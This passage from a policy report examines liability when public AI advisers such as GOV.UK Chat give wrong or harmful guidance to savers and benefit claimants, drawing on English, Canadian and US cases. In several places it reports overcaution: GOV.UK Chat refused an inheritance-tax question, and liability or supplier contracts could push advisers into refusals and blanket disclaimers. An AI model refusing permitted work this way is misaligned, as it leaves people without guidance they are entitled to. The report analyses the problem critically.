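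The draft is not yet law, but it should take effect in 2027 if Parliament passes the Finance Bill. Ingham (2026), in *HMRC to gain powers to inspect software behind tax calculations*, reports that HMRC published the draft on 13 July and closed its technical consultation on 7 September. Ingham quotes the tax insurance company Qdos, which expects HMRC to examine how software produced a figure as well as the figure itself. Qdos benefits from public concern about tax investigations because it sells protection against them, but its reading fits the explanatory note.

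HMRC says it will not routinely inspect people's private AI conversations, according to Eastern Eye's *Your AI chatbot history could become part of a tax investigation* (2026), but it could still inspect them in particular cases. A public adviser therefore cannot honestly promise that nobody in government will ever see a conversation, though it can promise not to send transcripts to benefit or tax investigators on its own initiative, and to delete them after a short, stated period.

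Deletion also has a downside for users. LITRG recommends taking screenshots of GOV.UK Chat's answers, and a person misled by the chatbot would want that evidence. But the same screenshot could show HMRC that the person had read a warning and ignored it. Letting users download a conversation before the service deletes its own copy would at least let them decide whether to keep a record.

An independent charity could reassure claimants better than a department could, although it too would have to comply with a valid legal demand. Anonymous use would reassure them more. GOV.UK Chat asks people to sign in with a One Login account, which requires an email address but no proof of identity. A nervous claimant may not see that this is less intrusive than a full identity check.

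People's reluctance to disclose personal information affects the three designs unequally. A paternalistic adviser needs to know a lot about a person to judge what is good for them, and a user-directed one needs at least an honest account of their goal. A neutral adviser needs very little. It can write "If your household gets universal credit, savings above £16,000 will end the claim" without asking whether the saver receives it. The other two can also use conditional statements like this when a question might frighten someone, and ask for personal details only when the answer would change what they say next.

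## Who is liable for wrong or harmful guidance

A saver who loses money after using a public adviser might complain that it gave them false information, steered them towards a poor choice, or failed to warn them. Their chances of compensation depend on which complaint they make and who runs the adviser.

### Three complaints

| Complaint | In the whole-pot request | Designs most exposed | Prospects in the English courts |
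|---|---|---|---|
| False fact | Puts the tax on the full withdrawal at £9,000 instead of £13,946 | All three | Possible, if someone was careless and had taken responsibility for the answer |
| Bad steering | Persuades the saver to wait, and they lose their home over rent arrears | Paternalistic | Harder, except for regulated advice |
| Failure to warn | Drafts the request without mentioning the universal credit limit | User-directed, sometimes neutral | Weakest, unless the service had taken on the job of warning people |

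A neutral adviser rarely faces complaints about steering users, but if it offers to set out the options and their consequences and leaves out an option or a consequence, it has done that job badly.

A claimant would try to present a missing warning as a false statement. For example, GOV.UK Chat's answer to LITRG about giving a house to a sister was untrue because it left out a condition.

### When a wrong answer is negligent

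English courts once refused to compensate people for purely financial losses caused by careless words, unless there was a contract or fraud. The House of Lords changed this in 1963. An advertising agency was personally liable for the cost of a client's advertisements, so it asked, through its own bank, whether the client was financially sound. As isurv's *Hedley Byrne & Co Ltd v Heller & Partners Ltd* recounts, the client's bank gave favourable references but said they were "without responsibility". The agency relied on them and lost a lot of money. The judges held that someone who takes responsibility for a statement can owe a duty of care to a person who relies on it, even without a contract. The agency still lost its case, because the bank had disclaimed responsibility.

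The UK Supreme Court, in *Banca Nazionale del Lavoro SPA v Playboy Club London Limited and others* (2018), confirmed that voluntary assumption of responsibility is still the foundation of the law. It quoted four conditions under which a duty typically exists: the adviser knows what the advice is for; the adviser knows that it will reach a particular person, or a member of a particular group, for that purpose; the adviser knows that the person is likely to act on it without checking elsewhere; and the person does so and suffers a loss.

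A page on GOV.UK is open to anyone for any purpose, so its publisher probably owes no such duty to each reader. A chatbot replies to one person who has just described what they want to do, so its provider is much closer to owing one. The provider would respond that it told users to check the answers. But when the Government Digital Service tested GOV.UK Chat, some users thought they could spot any inaccuracies themselves. A claimant could cite this research to argue that the provider knew people would not check.

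An adviser can be wrong without being negligent. Australia's Department of Social Services tells officials that their duty is only to take reasonable care when giving advice. For a chatbot, the people who build and run it must take that care. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts chaired by senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a legal statement on AI harms in July 2026. According to Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*, the taskforce would look for carelessness in decisions about design, testing and deployment, rather than in the output. A single bad answer about gifts is therefore weak evidence of negligence, but leaving the same mistake in place after LITRG had publicly reported it would be much harder to defend.

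The claimant must also show that the false statement caused the loss. Suppose the saver withdraws everything after being told the tax is £9,000. If knowing the true figure would have led them to spread the withdrawals over three years, they have lost £4,946. If they needed the cash and would have withdrawn everything anyway, they have lost nothing that a court would compensate.

### Moffatt v Air Canada

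The best-known ruling on a chatbot's mistake is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022, and Moffatt used Air Canada's website to look for a flight from Vancouver. The website's chatbot, quoted in the ruling, said that customers who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But its answer linked to a page where the airline stated that it did not accept applications after travel.

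Moffatt booked flights to Toronto and back and applied for a refund within a week, but the airline refused. It later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and offered a $200 coupon.

Air Canada argued before the tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. It pointed out that the correct rule was on its website and relied on contract terms that it did not submit as evidence. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, thought the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity, and called this "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of the website and that Air Canada was responsible for all of it.

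Rivers then found that the elements of negligent misrepresentation were met. The airline owed Moffatt a duty of care because it was a service provider dealing with a consumer. The chatbot's statement was misleading, and the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate. Moffatt's reliance was reasonable, since customers have no reason to know that one part of a website is more trustworthy than another. Without that statement, Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full fare.

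The tribunal awarded $650.88 in damages, the difference it calculated between the fares Moffatt paid and the bereavement fares. Interest and fees brought the total to $812.02. The fares itemised in the ruling differ by $670.88, so two addition errors seem to have cost Moffatt $20.

### Why an airline's case does not settle a government's position

The ruling does not bind British courts or other Canadian ones. In *Chatbots duty of care*, the barrister Wong describes it as apparently the only authority directly on the question, and notes that Rivers cited no earlier case to show that a duty of care exists. Wong expects English courts to recognise one where a company markets a chatbot as an intelligent assistant, but considers the question open.

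The UK taskforce reasoned differently from Rivers but reached a similar conclusion, that an organisation can be liable for a chatbot presented as speaking on its behalf. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that an AI system is not a legal person, so nobody can be liable for its wrongs as an employer is for an employee's. The organisation is instead liable for its own conduct. The taskforce's statement is not binding, though Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* reports that English judges have adopted the taskforce's earlier statements on other technologies.

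A government has at least two further defences. The duty in Moffatt came from a commercial relationship, which a free public service does not have with its users. Air Canada also never produced its contract terms, but the government publishes its own. The terms in the Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK app*, which also cover the chatbot, include the sentence "We do not publish advice on the GOV.UK app." They exclude liability for losses caused by negligence, including lost benefits, but not for fraudulent misrepresentation or for death or injury caused by negligence. In the chatbot's own terms, DSIT also tells users, "You are responsible for checking the accuracy of GOV.UK Chat's answers." That is close to the double-checking that Rivers thought customers should not have to do.

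Courts might not uphold these exclusions in every case. Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, which applies to government departments as well as companies, an unfair term or notice does not bind a consumer. In *Smith v Bush* (1989), the House of Lords refused to let a surveyor rely on a disclaimer against the buyer of a modest house, who had paid for the valuation and could not easily afford another. The government's position is stronger than the surveyor's because GOV.UK Chat is free and links to its sources, though less so against someone who uses the chatbot because they cannot understand those sources.

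Public bodies have also done well against negligence claims. Deka Chambers' *Public Authority Briefing December 2019* (2019) summarises a Supreme Court ruling that the same negligence rules apply to them as to private individuals. They have no general duty to protect people from harm unless they have taken on responsibility for doing so. This is a serious obstacle to complaints that a public body failed to warn someone.

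The High Court's *Murdoch v Department for Work and Pensions* (2010) shows how much a person can lose without a remedy in negligence. The department stopped Robert Murdoch's benefits because he had missed a medical examination, but letters about it had gone to the wrong address. After accepting its mistake, the department took months to restart his payments. Murdoch said he had borrowed £7,260 from an unregulated lender in the meantime and eventually repaid £67,000. CASCAIDr's *Robert Murdoch v Department for Work & Pensions [2010] EWHC 1988* (2017) reports that his claim failed because the judge found that a duty of care would be incompatible with the benefits legislation, and that the department had not voluntarily assumed responsibility towards him.

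That case was about running a benefits system, which the department has to do by law. The government doesn't have to offer a chatbot that answers personal questions, so a court could more easily find that the government had taken on responsibility for the answers. No English court has yet decided this.

### Wrong official information in the United States

American law is harsher. The US Supreme Court case *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990) concerned Charles Richmond, a former navy welder with impaired eyesight who received a disability pension and drove a school bus part-time. He would lose the pension if he earned too much, so before taking overtime in 1986 he asked a navy employment specialist about the limit. The specialist told him he was safe unless he exceeded it two years running, and gave him an official form with the same rule, but Congress had changed the period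 to one year in 1982. Richmond worked the overtime and lost six months' payments, worth $3,993.

Richmond argued that the government should have to stand by what its officials had told him, but the court disagreed. The Constitution allows money to leave the Treasury only when Congress has authorised it, and Congress had not authorised a pension for someone with Richmond's earnings. The majority reasoned that officials could otherwise rewrite the law by giving wrong advice. Richmond could not easily have sued for damages either, because the statute that permits negligence claims against the federal government excludes misrepresentation. Justice Stevens agreed with the outcome but thought the constitutional argument was a "red herring", since Congress had already set aside money for these pensions and the dispute was only about how to administer them.

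The form given to Richmond was correct when officials wrote it in 1981. A chatbot that draws on an outdated page would make the same mistake and could repeat it to thousands of people before anyone noticed.

Congress can provide a remedy, and sometimes has. A 1989 law covers people who miss out on Social Security because an official misinforms them about their eligibility. It treats them as having applied on the day they were misinformed, or on the day they became eligible if that was later. This helps people who met the conditions but did not claim, so it would not have helped Richmond, who had earned too much to qualify.

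### Official error and universal credit

British claimants used to be liable for benefit overpayments only if they had misrepresented or failed to disclose a relevant fact, as Spicker explains in *Discretion in overpayment recovery*. For universal credit, Parliament made every overpayment recoverable, including those caused by the Department for Work and Pensions' own mistakes, but allowed the department to waive repayment. In 2020/21 the department recorded 337,000 universal credit overpayments caused by official error and waived about ten, according to Public Law Project's *Note on R (K) v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2023).

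Public Law Project represented K, a single mother who works and cares for two disabled sons. The department kept paying her for the younger son after he started an apprenticeship, which ended her entitlement. She had given it the facts and asked several times whether the payments were right, and officials told her they were. Eighteen months later, the department demanded £8,623.20 back. Repaying this at £50 a month, close to the deduction it first proposed, would have taken about 14 years.

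In 2023 the High Court ruled that the department could not recover the money, because K had a "legitimate expectation" of keeping it. Williams's *Overpayments and 'legitimate expectation'* sets out what such a claim needs. The public body must have given a clear, unambiguous and unqualified assurance, the claimant must have disclosed all the relevant facts, and the court must judge that it would be unfair to let the body go back on its word. K had spent the money relying on the assurances, and had lost the chance to move her son to a course that would have kept her entitled.

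Richmond failed because the law forbade the payments he sought. K's claim did not face this obstacle because she asked the court to stop the department using a discretionary power to take money back. A legitimate expectation of this kind can therefore protect money that someone has already received, but it would not entitle them to a benefit for which they do not qualify.

Someone who relied on GOV.UK Chat would struggle to repeat K's success. The terms qualify every answer and include an instruction not to enter personal data, which makes it hard for users to disclose all the relevant facts. A court might also doubt whether a chatbot run by the Government Digital Service can give assurances on behalf of the Department for Work and Pensions.

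Procedure is another barrier. The Upper Tribunal confirmed in *Secretary of State for Work and Pensions v IL (ESA)* (2025) that claimants can appeal only the amount of these overpayments. To make an argument like K's, a claimant has to seek judicial review in the High Court, which has short deadlines and can be expensive.

### Ombudsmen and compensation schemes

The ombudsman route is free and covers more kinds of complaint. The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman investigates maladministration by government departments and many other public bodies. People normally complain to the body first and then ask an MP to refer the case. An ombudsman can criticise a body for steering someone badly or failing to warn them without deciding whether anyone owed a duty of care, but can only recommend compensation, not order it. In 2024 the ombudsman recommended £1,000 to £2,950 each for women whom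 the Department for Work and Pensions had told too late about the rise in their State Pension age. The government apologised for the delay but declined to pay.

Departments can also pay compensation voluntarily. The Department for Work and Pensions paid Murdoch £799.34 under a scheme it runs with the Treasury's authority, a small fraction of what he said the mistakes had cost him.

Customers of regulated financial advisers are much better protected. The adviser must recommend something suitable and explain its main disadvantages, so the customer can complain about false information, an unsuitable recommendation or a missing warning. The Financial Ombudsman Service decides what is fair and reasonable, and can award more than £400,000. If the customer accepts an award, the firm must pay it.

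| Source of help | Who handles an unresolved complaint | Can they order payment? |
|---|---|---|
| Regulated adviser | Financial Ombudsman Service | Yes |
| Firm offering targeted support | Financial Ombudsman Service, judging it against the rules for that service | Yes |
| MoneyHelper | Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman | No, only recommend it |
| GOV.UK Chat | Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman | No, only recommend it |
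| General-purpose chatbot | Usually only a court | Yes, but suing is rarely worth the cost |

The saver could therefore receive the same sentence, "You should wait until April", from three sources and have a strong remedy against only one. This gap is likely to matter more as AI systems start to act for people. Mills expects harder questions about consent, accountability and redress to replace questions about accuracy, and warns that responsibility will be harder to trace when models change over time and firms depend on outside suppliers.

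### Product liability and financial loss

Product liability might offer an easier route, because the injured person has to prove that a product was defective but not that anyone was careless. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product.

The EU's product liability directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data not used professionally, but not purely financial loss. A saver who paid £4,946 too much tax would have no claim under it. A patient injured after a chatbot gave wrong information about stopping a medicine might have one, though the developer could argue that the fault lay in the information, which the directive does not treat as a product. The EU also proposed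 an AI liability directive to make negligence claims easier to prove, but dropped it. Claims for purely financial loss therefore depend mainly on each country's own law.

The directive does not govern a claim in England, where the older Consumer Protection Act 1987 has a similar gap. Slaughter and May report the taskforce's view that the Act covers only death, injury and damage to private property, and probably matters for AI only when the system is built into a physical product. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports that the Law Commission is reviewing the Act. But extending it to software would not help the saver unless Parliament also added financial loss.

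### Why liability can make advisers less helpful

Suppose 1,000 savers plan to empty their pension pots in March, and a recommendation to delay half the withdrawal until April would persuade 400 of them. Of those, 380 save £4,054 each in tax, or about £1.54 million in all. The other 20 needed the money in March and lose £10,000 each, or £200,000 in all. The savers as a group gain £1.34 million, but a service that is liable for bad recommendations owes £200,000 and receives none of the savings. If it recommends nothing, it owes nothing, and if the government runs the service, the government also collects the £1.54 million in tax that the 380 would have saved.

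Organisations can protect themselves with disclaimers even more easily than with silence. Shoosmiths' *New tech, old law part 2* tells them to warn that a chatbot's output may be inaccurate and does not represent their views. This is sound legal advice for the organisation, but a blanket warning does little to help the user.

The US Supreme Court used this argument to defend its decision against Richmond. If the government were liable for what its officials told people, the majority wrote, the result might be "not more reliable advice, but less advice", and people of limited means would suffer most. The concern is reasonable, but the court offered little evidence of how large the effect would be, and people of limited means are also the least able to absorb losses from wrong advice.

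Protection from liability does not necessarily make an adviser less cautious, either. GOV.UK Chat's terms already exclude most claims, yet it refused to explain how to reduce inheritance tax. Fear of embarrassment can make a public body cautious even when nobody can sue it.

One way to correct the imbalance would be to make public bodies liable for some omissions. A public body could publish the warnings that its adviser must give on each topic, such as the tax bill and the universal credit limit for a pension withdrawal. The body would be liable if the adviser left one out, but protected if the adviser gave them and the user went ahead anyway. A short fixed list would be easier to follow than a general duty to warn, which would encourage the adviser to mention everything.

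### Testing the remedies

**A right to rely on official answers** could be weak or strong. Under the weakest version, the government would promise not to fine anyone who followed its chatbot's answer in good faith. Users would still be responsible for complying with tax rules whatever the chatbot told them, as LITRG reminds them. A stronger version would also stop the government reclaiming money already paid, as K's case did, but without the need for a High Court claim. This would partly restore the older rule on benefits that Spicker describes. The strongest version would pay people whatever the chatbot had told them they would get. The court's objection in Richmond is persuasive here, because a software fault could create entitlements that no legislature had approved.

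Even the milder versions need limits, because some users would leave out awkward facts or ask the same question ten times and keep the answer they like best. The right should cover only ordinary questions, and only when the user gave the facts the adviser asked for. That would give the service a reason to ask for the relevant facts.

No-fault compensation would suit losses that are too small to justify a lawsuit. Suppose an adviser gives a million answers a year, 10% contain a mistake, and one mistake in 100 costs somebody £500. Compensating all of these losses would cost £500,000, or 50p an answer. The cost could be far higher if a few mistakes concerned whole pensions, so the scheme would probably need a cap. It should also cover only false facts and missing required warnings, because it would be expensive to establish whether a saver was right to wait. Since disclaimers would not affect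 payment, a service would have less reason to rely on them. It could still avoid claims by refusing to answer, so someone would need to monitor refusals.

**Saved transcripts** help claimants pursue any of these remedies. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, and Williams advises claimants to print their online universal credit journal for the same reason. A screenshot is easy to fake and may omit the earlier messages. A better record would be a downloadable copy of the whole conversation, with the date, the model version, the source pages and a digital signature that shows whether anyone has altered it. But if the service deleted its own copy to protect privacy, it could no longer tell whether a claimant had left out less favourable conversations.

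**Contracts with the model's supplier** can determine who finally pays. The taskforce gives the example of an NHS trust, which cannot escape liability to a patient by blaming the developer of a faulty diagnostic tool. Mills & Reeve note that the trust could then seek a contribution from the developer under a 1978 Act. The claim works only if the developer is also liable for the harm, and the taskforce thinks makers of general-purpose models usually will not be liable for harm they could not foresee. A public body that wants its supplier to share the cost therefore has to put this in the contract. Users should still be able to claim from the public body alone, because they cannot tell whether a mistake came from the model, the instructions or an outdated page.

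The supplier would charge for taking on the risk, and might make its model more reluctant to recommend anything. The contract could limit this by tying payments to agreed tests for false answers, needless refusals and missing warnings. DSIT records that Anthropic provided advice and engineering support for GOV.UK Chat, but the published record does not set out who would pay if an answer caused a loss.
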